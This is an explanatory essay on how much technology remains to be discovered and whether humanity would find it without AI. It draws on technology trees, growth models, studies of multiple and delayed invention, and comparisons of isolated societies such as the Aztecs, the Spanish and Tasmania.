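# How much technology remains to be discovered, and would humanity find it without AI?

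## What the question is and how it can be answered

Nearly every invention uses earlier ones as parts, tools or sources of ideas, so what a society can invent next depends on what it already has. All possible discoveries and inventions, linked by which ones require which others, form a technology tree that humanity has partly explored. Growth economists and philosophers have long asked how much of the tree remains and whether people would reach the rest. The question has practical importance for AI that can do research, because such AI adds something the world would otherwise lack only when it makes a discovery that people would never have made. It can only bring forward the discoveries they would have made anyway.

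Forecasts about AI depend on the answer. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes her and objects that the timing depends both on how capable the AI is and on how hard those technologies are to build, which almost nobody has studied.

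### The tree as a graph

The name "technology tree" comes from games. The board game Civilization (1980) and Sid Meier's video game version of 1991 let players unlock inventions in a branching order. *Technology Trees*, a comparison of four historical strategy games, finds the device deterministic because it forces history into a set sequence. A tree that records actual history need not do that. It is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each point is a technology, and an arrow runs from it to each technology that developed from it. A point can have several incoming arrows, unlike a branch on a real tree, which grows from only one place. The punch card that programmed silk looms, for instance, drew on both paper and musical organs.

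One short chain of discoveries begins with the Geissler tube, a curiosity of the 1850s made of blown glass and filled with gas that lit up in odd colours. It led to the discovery of cathode rays, which turned out to be electrons, and then to the thermionic diode of 1904, which started the electronics industry. The tube also led to neon lighting, X-rays and the television screen.

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer in Montreal, has drawn a graph of this kind for all of history, which he described in the magazine Asterisk. He compiled it by hand, mostly from Wikipedia, recording a link wherever an article described one invention as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of an earlier one. He turned to scholarly books and papers where Wikipedia looked doubtful. He defines a technology as knowledge that people create on purpose, for a practical end, and embody in something physical.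 This definition excludes democracy and business models, and he concedes that it fits awkwardly with accidents such as vulcanised rubber. He included an invention if it had its own Wikipedia page and gave people a new capability, and he dated it by its first practical version. The dating takes judgement. The light-emitting diode, for example, could be dated to 1927, 1962 or 1968.

When Fortier-Dubois wrote, the tree held over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. By July 2025, it had grown to 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections, according to *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025). That is still little more than one connection per technology, far too few to list everything each invention needed. Fortier-Dubois acknowledges this, and says that months into the project he was still finding omissions such as the compass and semiconductors.

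Even a complete version of the tree would show nothing of the unexplored part, because an invention enters the tree only after somebody has made it. Chemists could predict what would fill the gaps in the periodic table because the elements follow a rule, but nobody knows a comparable rule for inventions. The tree also includes both necessary connections and historical influences. Weather forecasting needed the telegraph, or something like it, because messages had to travel faster than the weather. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired an astronomer's "photographic revolver" of 1874, which inspired a photographic gun, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera, but this history doesn't show that cinema needed handguns. Some connections would have been impossible to see beforehand. Scotch tape, invented in 1930, made possible the discovery of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in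 2004. The project's website, also called *Historical Tech Tree*, disclaims any aim of predicting future technology, except in the weak sense that knowing history improves one's model of the world.

### Depth, reach and timing

People who ask how much technology remains to be discovered often combine three questions: how much remains (depth), whether people would find it without AI (reach), and when they would (timing). An answer to one settles little about the others. There might be a great deal left, most of it beyond any human researcher, or only a few inventions left, all well within human reach.

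We can sometimes predict how far technology will eventually advance without being able to predict how soon. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose location we can't predict one hour into her journey, though we can predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

The no-AI path is the course that discovery would take if people did all the research with ordinary computers. It could differ from the path that includes AI in three ways. In the delay case, it reaches the same discoveries later. In the ceiling case, it stops, or slows almost to a stop, short of what would be discovered with AI. In the fork case, it leads to a different set of technologies, and the difference lasts.

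Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as research does not effectively cease. Applied to the no-AI path, this amounts to the delay case. Funding decisions would change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones people eventually obtain. Either people would reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding would make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

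He also describes how the conjecture could fail. Some physically possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it, which is a ceiling. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. That would be a fork if they had permanently taken another branch, and Bostrom allows that there may be "bifurcation points" at which history could take either path. Research might also stop before the work is complete, in which case the conjecture would be true but irrelevant.

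The argument from general progress works well for a capability that gets cheaper as the technology around it improves. It works less well for one that needs a long, dedicated effort whose intermediate steps are useless on their own, because people would have no other reason to take those steps. The argument also concerns capabilities, and two quite different machines can provide the same one. If technological development forks, the different paths may therefore still lead to the same capabilities, which would make the fork matter much less.

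Nothing requires one case to hold everywhere. Medicine might be a matter of delay while some branch of mathematics has a ceiling.

### Where technology could end

How much technology remains to be discovered depends partly on what counts as technology. Bostrom includes all useful information that people can pass on through culture, so language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. His definition is far broader than Fortier-Dubois's and suits this question better, since a proof or an algorithm can be as much a discovery as a machine.

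The answer also depends on which limit is meant. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) separates a physical limit from an economic one. The physical limit comes from the laws of nature, which rule out a perpetual motion machine. The economic limit comes from cost. Engineers could dig a canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would cost more than it was worth. Huebner, a physicist, expects technology to reach the economic limit first, and estimated that it was 85 per cent of the way there in 2004. A later section examines his evidence. The economic limit can move, because other inventions change the cost of labour, energy and materials. A project that is too expensive with human diggers might be affordable with cheap enough machines.

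In his later writing, Bostrom calls the far end of technological development "technological maturity", the state in which a civilisation's capabilities give it economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation could be mature in this sense with whole areas of technology unexplored, provided that those areas would add little to what it could already do.

A third kind of limit is the ability of the researchers. Huebner suggests, as an alternative explanation of his own data, that the slowdown he finds might come from the limits of the human brain. In that case there could be plenty left to discover, and he lists AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline. The same curve would also fit if there were little left to discover, and most of the evidence from slowing progress is hard to interpret for this reason.

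### What "without AI" leaves out

The no-AI path includes computers, which have contributed to discovery for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,834 configurations, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. No person could have checked them by hand. But people devised the argument and decided what the computer would check, so a proof of this sort belongs to the no-AI path.

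A discovery involves AI when the system itself supplies the conjecture, the design or the line of proof. Some cases are borderline. Automated theorem provers, which use rules of thumb to decide which logical steps to try first, have found new proofs of known theorems, and one could reasonably count them as AI or as ordinary programs. This choice affects the answer to whether humanity could find the remaining technology without AI, because a result that AI found first is evidence of a human limit only if people using ordinary programs could not have found it too.

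AI is itself one of the technologies in the tree, so the no-AI path by definition lacks anything that has AI as a component, such as the robotaxis at the recent end of Fortier-Dubois's tree. The more interesting question is which technologies with no AI inside them would be found late, or never, if people had to discover them without AI. The no-AI path still allows for more researchers, better schooling, and even people who have found ways to raise their own intelligence.

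### The idea production function

Economists have a standard way to describe the pace of discovery. An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the ideas already found. Its simplest useful form, which appears in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, is

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S the number of researchers and α a constant. The growth that each researcher produces, α × A^(−β), is research productivity. Since nobody can count ideas directly, economists usually measure A by its effects, as the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

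The key parameter is β, which measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, ideas do not get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate for ever. Each doubling of technology halves research productivity if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3. Researchers estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. Bloom and colleagues get 3.4 for the United States economy as a whole but only 0.2 for computer chips, where density grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent.

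Other growth models are special cases of a slightly longer equation, which raises the number of researchers to the power λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) classifies these models by their values of β and λ. If both are zero, technology improves at a fixed rate however many people work on it. Setting β to zero and λ to one gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which more researchers mean permanently faster growth.

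The length of a delay depends on β. Suppose technology starts out growing at 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers never changes. If β is zero, technology doubles in about 70 years and doubles again in the next 70. If β is 3, the first doubling takes about 230 years and the second nearly 1,900 more. Even then, progress never stops. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that in models where everyone has some chance of producing ideas, a constant population raises living standards without bound, at an ever slower rate. But anyone alive at the start would find a 2,000-year wait hard to distinguish from a ceiling, so the definition of the ceiling case includes a path that slows almost to a stop.

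We cannot use the equation to estimate how much technology remains to be discovered, because it sets no upper limit on A, whatever the value of β. Anyone who uses it has already assumed that there will always be more to discover.

Other evidence has to fill that gap, and each kind bears on some of the three questions more than on others. Multiple invention, in which separate people or teams independently make the same discovery, is evidence on reach and on the fork case. So is the record of societies that developed without contact with one another. Counts of discoveries and measurements of research productivity are mainly evidence on timing, and they bear on depth only with a further assumption about why progress slows. Mathematical models of the ideas that remain make such assumptions explicit. Projections of the number of future researchers bear on both reach and timing. The most direct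 evidence on depth comes from the limits set by physics and from exploratory engineering, which uses known physical laws to work out whether a technology nobody can yet build is possible and how someone could build it. This evidence doesn't show who would manage to build the technology, or when. Results that AI has already produced are the newest evidence on reach, and they are strongest where able people had tried for a long time and failed.

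## How often inventions were made twice, and how long they waited

The clearest evidence that a discovery didn't depend on its discoverer is that somebody else made it too. Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray submitted a competing design. Without Bell, the world would probably still have had a telephone at about the same time. When AI makes a discovery first, we can similarly ask how long people would have taken to make it themselves.

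### Lists without a denominator

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries made independently by more than one person, in a paper titled "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They remarked that further research could extend the list considerably (quoted in the online magazine Heleo). In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted more than 260 cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all noticed the pattern independently over the previous century and a half.

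*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post, quotes Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those that only one person made. Part of his evidence was that other scientists rediscovered many of Henry Cavendish's findings, which had stayed unknown after his death. Merton still thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken many of them to do it.

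The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that almost every one was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

A list of examples can't support claims like these, because it doesn't show how many discoveries there were in total. The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people who compiled the lists never tried to survey all ideas. The 150 cases could be half of all important discoveries or a tiny fraction of them.

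The lists also omit people who tried and failed. Merton wrote that we usually know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and never solved it. He therefore held that discoveries are inevitable "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", one of which is that enough competent people are working on the problem. If a funding agency tries to avoid duplication by paying only one team, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

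Discoveries with a single discoverer are no easier to interpret. Once somebody publishes a result, the people most likely to have found it independently read about it and turn to something else. They finish their own attempt only if the first result stays secret, or if something such as a war stops the two groups from communicating.

### Surveys, proteins and patents

Several researchers have since tried to estimate what share of all discoveries are made more than once. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. According to Clancy's account of the survey, 63 per cent said this had happened at least once, and 16 per cent said more than once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents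 were on average halfway through their projects, so he doubles this to get a chance of about 2.5 per cent per project. This fits reasonably well with the 63 per cent figure, since a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of being beaten to publication, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

Structural biology provides a better count. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find teams that had each finished the same or a very similar structure before either could see the other's. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited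 the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited its version a week later. The Leiden researchers learned about the other team while their paper was under review, and reported that the two results were essentially identical.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects in their data. A given project had a 2.9 per cent chance of losing a race. Structural biologists think losing is far more common. When Hill and Stein asked several hundred of them to imagine having just finished a very promising project, they put the chance of losing at 27 per cent on average. In the closest comparison in the data, a set of projects associated with the leading journals, 8.1 per cent lost.

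The 2.9 per cent understates how much work teams do in parallel, because it covers only the last few months of each project. For some projects, Hill and Stein also knew when the experiments took place. Among these, 1,778 teams lost a race after collecting their measurements but before depositing a structure, compared with 979 that lost after depositing one. The data do not include teams that gave up before depositing anything.

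Clancy describes two further attempts to measure the rate in scientific papers. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers went on using. They found 3,488, and 197 of them (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. That count includes words that the same authors used in two of their own papers, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other authors regularly cite together for the same point. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. His method can detect a pair only if both papers attract enough citations and the text of the citing papers is available, so it works better for finding examples than for estimating how common they are.

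Patents give the lowest rate of duplicate invention. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly corresponding years and gets a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

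This rate is low partly because a case reached a decision only if two parties applied and the office noticed the overlap. A rival who heard about the other invention and stopped work left no record.

Rejected patent applications give a different result. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents, examiners later cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of those rejections concerned a single overlapping claim that the applicant could rewrite. After a rough correction for this, Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of patents are reinvented within ten years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. He doesn't put much weight on the number, because some of the later applicants had probably copied the earlier patent, while other people who could have reinvented it searched the records first and gave up.

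### Why major inventions had so many inventors

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found a far higher rate by looking only at major inventions. Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to those with a profound, global and lasting effect. He kept the 190 or so from 1800 to 1970, a well-documented period, and searched the history of each for other inventors.

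Potter accepted three kinds of parallel effort. The least demanding was a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own, although he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Potter also accepted serious attempts that started from a workable idea but failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach with which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded. The most demanding kind was a second success or near-success, such as the jet engines that Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed independently in the 1930s.

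Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had some parallel effort. In 72 cases (38 per cent), more than one person or team had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. The overall rate hardly changed between 1800 and 1970, though parallel successes may have become a little rarer in the twentieth century. The rate was also similar across electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

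These figures are high, but well below Lemley's "almost all". They may also be somewhat too high, because it is hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Potter left out cases that looked like copying, such as that of Thomas Hancock, who apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter usually accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent, and he kept inventors who might only have heard of someone else's work.

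Potter's figure of 55 per cent is higher than Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent partly because he used a looser definition of a duplicate. He accepted an unbuilt design from decades earlier, whereas Hill and Stein required two finished results within months of each other. Even so, his stricter count of 38 per cent is more than ten times their rate for structural biology.

The main reason is probably that important problems attract more people. Steel that rusted, lamps that set fire to mines and gunpowder that filled a battlefield with smoke were conspicuous and expensive problems, and the people who tried to solve them had the same materials and techniques. Structural biology provides good evidence for this explanation. In a separate paper that Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only facts available before anyone started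 work. Many more groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular cluster of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers involved in races also received more citations, averaging 26 over five years compared with 17 for the rest. Patent examiners, too, cite valuable patents more often than others when they reject later applications.

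Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are fairly secure against the loss of any one discoverer, but that peripheral ones are not. Probably no one else would have produced a paper or patent picked at random, which matters little if it is unimportant. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will be looking for them. This fits Lemley's observation that inventions with a single inventor often began with an accident or an error, which others could not have set out to repeat.

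Potter thinks the danger may be smaller than Clancy suggests. His list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of parallel effort was still high. He calls this weak evidence because he couldn't separate those inventions from the ones people had recognised as important in advance. The 45 per cent of inventions for which he found no parallel effort could include many whose importance people recognised only later.

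If individuals matter so little to major inventions, rerunning history with different people would produce much the same set. That is evidence against the fork case, but only up to a point. Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented light bulbs in 1880, had read the same science and lived in trading economies that wanted the same product. The fact that both invented it shows that the light bulb didn't depend on Edison, but doesn't show whether a civilisation with different science or needs would have invented it.

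### From a yearly chance to a long delay

Clancy uses the measured rates to estimate how long the world would wait for an idea that its first discoverer abandoned. Suppose that a researcher needs a year to develop and publish an idea, and that there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance of somebody else publishing it during that year. The researcher drops it, and everyone else's chance stays the same in each following year. If that yearly chance is p, the probability that nobody has published the idea after n years is

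(1 − p)^n

If the yearly chance p that someone finds an idea is 2 per cent, the idea has a 67 per cent chance of remaining unfound after 20 years. If p is 3 per cent, that chance is 54 per cent. If the work takes two years, p applies to each two-year period instead of each year, and the figures rise to 82 and 74 per cent. For important ideas, Clancy tries a yearly chance of 10 per cent, which would leave only 12 per cent of them unfound after 20 years.

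The 10 per cent is only an example, but Hill and Stein's data suggest that it isn't unreasonably high. Their 2.9 per cent covers a period of two to six months, which would add up to between 6 and 16 per cent over a year if the chance were constant. It probably isn't constant, because a new technique can lead several teams to work on the same protein at once, and a protein that nobody solves in that first rush might take much longer.

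Discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so delays add up. If ten discoveries must be made in sequence, and the next one always has a chance p of being made in any given year, the average wait for each is 1/p years. The whole sequence then takes 100 years on average if p is 10 per cent, and 400 years if p is 2.5 per cent.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Unfound after 20 years | Unfound after 50 years | Average wait for one | Average time for ten in sequence |
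|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 28% | 40 years | 400 years |
| 0.8% | 85% | 67% | 125 years | 1,250 years |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

Actual chains would be shorter or longer than this by chance, with a standard deviation of about 30 years for the chain that averages 100 years and about 125 for the one that averages 400. A single difficult discovery can take longer than all the others combined. If nine discoveries each have a 10 per cent chance a year and a tenth has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chain takes 1,090 years on average, and the difficult discovery accounts for 1,000 of them.

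The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, that luck at one step doesn't affect the next, and that there is only one route. Each assumption is probably at least slightly wrong. More researchers would raise the chance, and progress in neighbouring fields might too, as Bostrom argues when he predicts that people will eventually obtain every important capability. Clancy allows for this, but also for the possibility that an idea everyone has missed becomes less likely to occur to anyone as science moves on.

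The delay also depends on how inventions build on one another. A second route to the same capability would shorten it, but many inventions need several earlier ones and must wait for the last of them. If an invention needs three others, each with a 10 per cent chance of being made in any year, the average wait for all three is about 18 years, compared with 10 years for a single one.

In this calculation, the delay case and the ceiling case differ only in the size of p, because any chance above zero eventually leads to the discovery. Important, widely recognised problems seem to belong in the top row of the table, where AI would bring a discovery forward by about a decade. For discoveries in the bottom row, progress without AI comes close to hitting a ceiling.

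### How long inventions waited

Even if people often make the same invention independently, there can still be long delays. Several people might make an invention in the same year, but a century after it first became possible. To rule this out, someone has to work out when each invention became possible.

In 2026 Potter attempted this for 166 inventions, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate when each first became feasible and when it became straightforward to make. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, which puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

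People made 90 per cent of the inventions within 50 years of the date when they became straightforward to make. The waits were longer when counted from the earliest feasible date, and 30 of the 166 inventions took more than a century. Inventions made after 1900 generally had shorter waits than earlier ones.

Tabarrok finds the overall result reassuring but notes exceptions. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came fairly late. He asks whether these inventions have anything in common but does not answer.

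Some inventions may have waited because they were feasible long before anyone would pay for them. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, by the writer Jason Crawford, argues that a wait needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. Crawford first asks whether the invention was technically possible, then whether it had a market. A wait counted from when an invention became technically possible may therefore include decades in which it would have been useless or too expensive. This explanation seems less convincing for anaesthesia, since people had always wanted surgery to hurt less.

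If every invention had the same constant chance of appearing once it was straightforward, Potter's result of 90 per cent within 50 years would imply a chance of about 4.5 per cent a year. That is between Clancy's yearly figure for ordinary papers and the one he tries for important ideas. The average wait would be 22 years, and a chain of ten inventions would take about 220. Real waits surely varied a great deal around that average, as the stethoscope shows.

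The dates are an AI model's judgements, and they could be wrong in either direction. Tabarrok says that ideas that look late often turn out, on closer study, to have needed some precursor. If the model missed that precursor, it would have dated the invention's feasibility too early and made the wait look too long. It could just as easily make the wait look too short. Histories of an invention describe the components its inventor used, so a model trained on them may treat a component as essential when something older would have worked. The same confusion between what an invention needed and what merely influenced it affects trees of past technology. Potter has published the prompt and the model's full output for each invention, so specialists can check the dates one at a time.

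### Discoveries that left no trace

Like trees of past technology, all these records contain only what somebody has found or made. They leave out, for example, any useful material that no one ever thought to make. Estimates based on them therefore overstate how easily people find things.

The exaggeration could be very large. Suppose that 200 inventions became feasible two centuries ago, and that each year people have a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the first hundred and a 0.01 per cent chance of finding each of the second hundred. By now they would have found practically all of the first hundred and about two of the second. A historian would see 102 inventions, nearly all made within a few decades of becoming possible and many made by several people. The historian would see almost the same thing if the second hundred had never been feasible. High rates of multiple invention and short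 waits could therefore occur whether people find nearly everything or miss half.

The same bias may explain some of the shortening of gaps after 1900. If more and more inventions become feasible over time, the recent ones we know about will include many that people found quickly, because the slow ones from the same period haven't arrived yet. More researchers and better communication could also have shortened the waits, and Potter's dates aren't enough to separate these causes.

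His long gaps at least show that people can overlook a feasible invention for generations. In 1800 surgeons operated without general anaesthesia, and they could not have learned from the historical record available to them that it was already feasible. People are presumably overlooking other feasible inventions now, but we can't count them from the history of successful ones.

Famous unsolved problems are a partial exception, since people have written down what they were trying to do and how they failed. These records give at least a partial count of the able people who tried without success, which Merton's evidence lacks.

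## What separated societies discovered

Edison and Swan could invent the same lamp partly because they had read the same science. Societies that had no contact are a stricter test of whether technology could have developed differently, because their histories were in effect independent. The largest such separation ended around 1500, when Europeans reached the Americas. People there had been developing their own technology for more than 10,000 years.

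In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that the technology tree is "discovered, not forged". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They predict that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. Besides inventions that several people made independently, their main evidence is how much the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common when they met in 1519. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public plazas, used a zero, wove and dyed cotton, traded with currency and built huge stone structures. Both had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies.

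Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare the eyes of vertebrates with those of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but have a similar camera-like structure. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had already made a similar argument, based on cases where different people independently invented the same thing. He argues that if history ran again, the same inventions should appear in a very similar order.

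The Spanish had not invented most of the things on this list. Their zero, for example, came from India through Arabic mathematicians. So the comparison is between two hemispheres and covers two runs of history, however many civilisations each contained. Barnett and colleagues also write that widely separated civilisations independently developed metallurgy, the wheel and writing, but that claim has to be checked for each technology.

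### Farming, writing and metal

Farming is the best evidence for the determinists. Archaeologists recognise about ten places where people began growing crops without learning it from anyone else, among them south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. They all began within the last 12,000 years or so, after our species had lived by hunting and gathering for nearly 300,000 years. The timing suggests a common cause, probably the warmer and steadier climate that followed the last ice age.

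People invented writing at least three times: in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC, in China by about 1200 BC, and in Mesoamerica (Mexico and northern Central America) in the first millennium BC. Egypt may be a fourth case, unless its scribes got the idea from Mesopotamia. Smelting, the extraction of metal from ore, began in or near south-west Asia by about 5000 BC. It began independently in the Andes thousands of years later and probably spread from there to Mexico.

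| Technology | Separate origins | Some places where people did without it before outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | About ten | Most of Australia, the Arctic |
| Writing | At least three | The Inca empire, all of North America above Mexico |
| Smelting | At least two | Australia, Polynesia |
| Wheel | Probably two | The Inca empire; Mesoamerica, except on toys |
| Iron smelting | One or two, in Eurasia and perhaps Africa | All of the Americas |

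Both hemispheres eventually arrived at farming, writing and metal, but the dates differ by thousands of years and the order was not even roughly the same. Mesopotamians smelted copper long before they wrote anything. The Maya had writing, a zero and large stone cities for centuries before they had metal. The Incas worked bronze and governed millions of people without writing, keeping their accounts on knotted cords.

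The wheel is harder for the determinists to explain. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts and had no potter's wheel, as Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, points out in *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal published by the Cosmos Institute. They had roads, including a Maya causeway that ran almost straight for over sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs.

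A determinist could argue that the Inca had little use for carts because their roads climbed mountains by flights of steps, where a pack animal is more useful. That doesn't explain the absence of the potter's wheel, which needs neither animals nor roads. Perhaps Mesoamerican potters felt little need for one because they already made excellent pots by hand and in moulds. If so, a society can know a principle and have an obvious use for it, yet not apply it for centuries because its existing methods are good enough.

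Drago adds cases in which a technology disappeared. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical machine in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago also notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

The determinists' best reply is that we have to wait longer. Geared machines came back, scientists have worked out the Roman recipe, and states now cover nearly all the land on Earth. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still appear. Determinists who make it also give up most of their original claim. They had predicted the order in which things would appear, and now predict only that they will appear eventually, with no limit on the delay.

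His better point is that a technology can spread without anyone reinventing it. Mexico City has cars because people elsewhere invented them. European conquest ended the independent development of societies in the Americas before anyone could see whether they would have produced carts, iron or engines.

### Tasmania

Isolated societies can also lose technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland roughly 12,000 years ago, and its few thousand people had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans came. Archaeologists find bone tools in the island's older deposits but none from about the last 3,000 years. The Tasmanians also stopped eating fish, which their ancestors had caught. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or axes with handles. Mainlanders had all three, though they may have acquired some after the separation.

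In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation based on how people learn. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies vary, however, by an amount that depends on β, and a large population will contain a few people who by luck or insight surpass their model. Average skill then changes in each generation by

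β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

where N is the number of learners. Skill grows only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β of 7, about 600 people are enough. A skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,600, and one with a ratio of 12 needs over 90,000. A small population can therefore keep its simple techniques while its difficult ones decay.

Other researchers doubt that population size explains what happened in Tasmania. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and other game provided more food for the same effort, in which case they made a sensible choice and didn't lose a skill they needed. The archaeological record doesn't settle the matter. If Henrich is right, though, population can limit how far an isolated society's technology advances, and a small one will never develop some technologies, however long it has.

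### Which societies count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues compared two empires with cities, kings and tax collectors. They would have found much less convergence if they had compared Spain with Tasmania. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, warns that choosing societies this way can lead to circular reasoning. If we call a society a civilisation only when it has certain technologies, all civilisations will have them by definition.

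Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected cases in which premodern technology took surprising directions. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, became a powerful hierarchical society without writing. Pacific islanders navigated with the help of stick charts, which served as memory aids. In a separate project, Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned after developing them, though many need further study.

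Determinists can dismiss such cases as frivolous, as dead ends, or as responses to local materials and needs. Maas rejects each of these as a general explanation and spends most of his essay on a fourth, that these societies were not really technological. He tries five criteria for a technological society: famous monuments, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience, and contribution to the industrial revolution. The surviving evidence distorts several of them. In the second century AD, the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet high, far taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned the towers down, and few people today have heard of them.

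The criterion he takes most seriously is that a branch of technology counts only if it could have led to the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about what made industry possible. If it was cheap coal, few earlier inventions mattered much, whereas if it was printing, whatever printing required mattered. Until they agree, nobody can say which of the divergent branches were dead ends.

The determinists can still reply that their claim was conditional. Barnett and colleagues wrote that isolated societies converge "when facing similar problems and resource constraints", and a few thousand hunter-gatherers did not face the problems of an empire. This reply seems fair, but the condition makes the claim much less useful for prediction, because the problems a society faces depend partly on the technology it already has. Farming created the need for granaries, land records and tax officials.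 If one society takes up farming and another does not, they will face different problems, and the theory no longer predicts that they will converge.

### Small events with lasting effects

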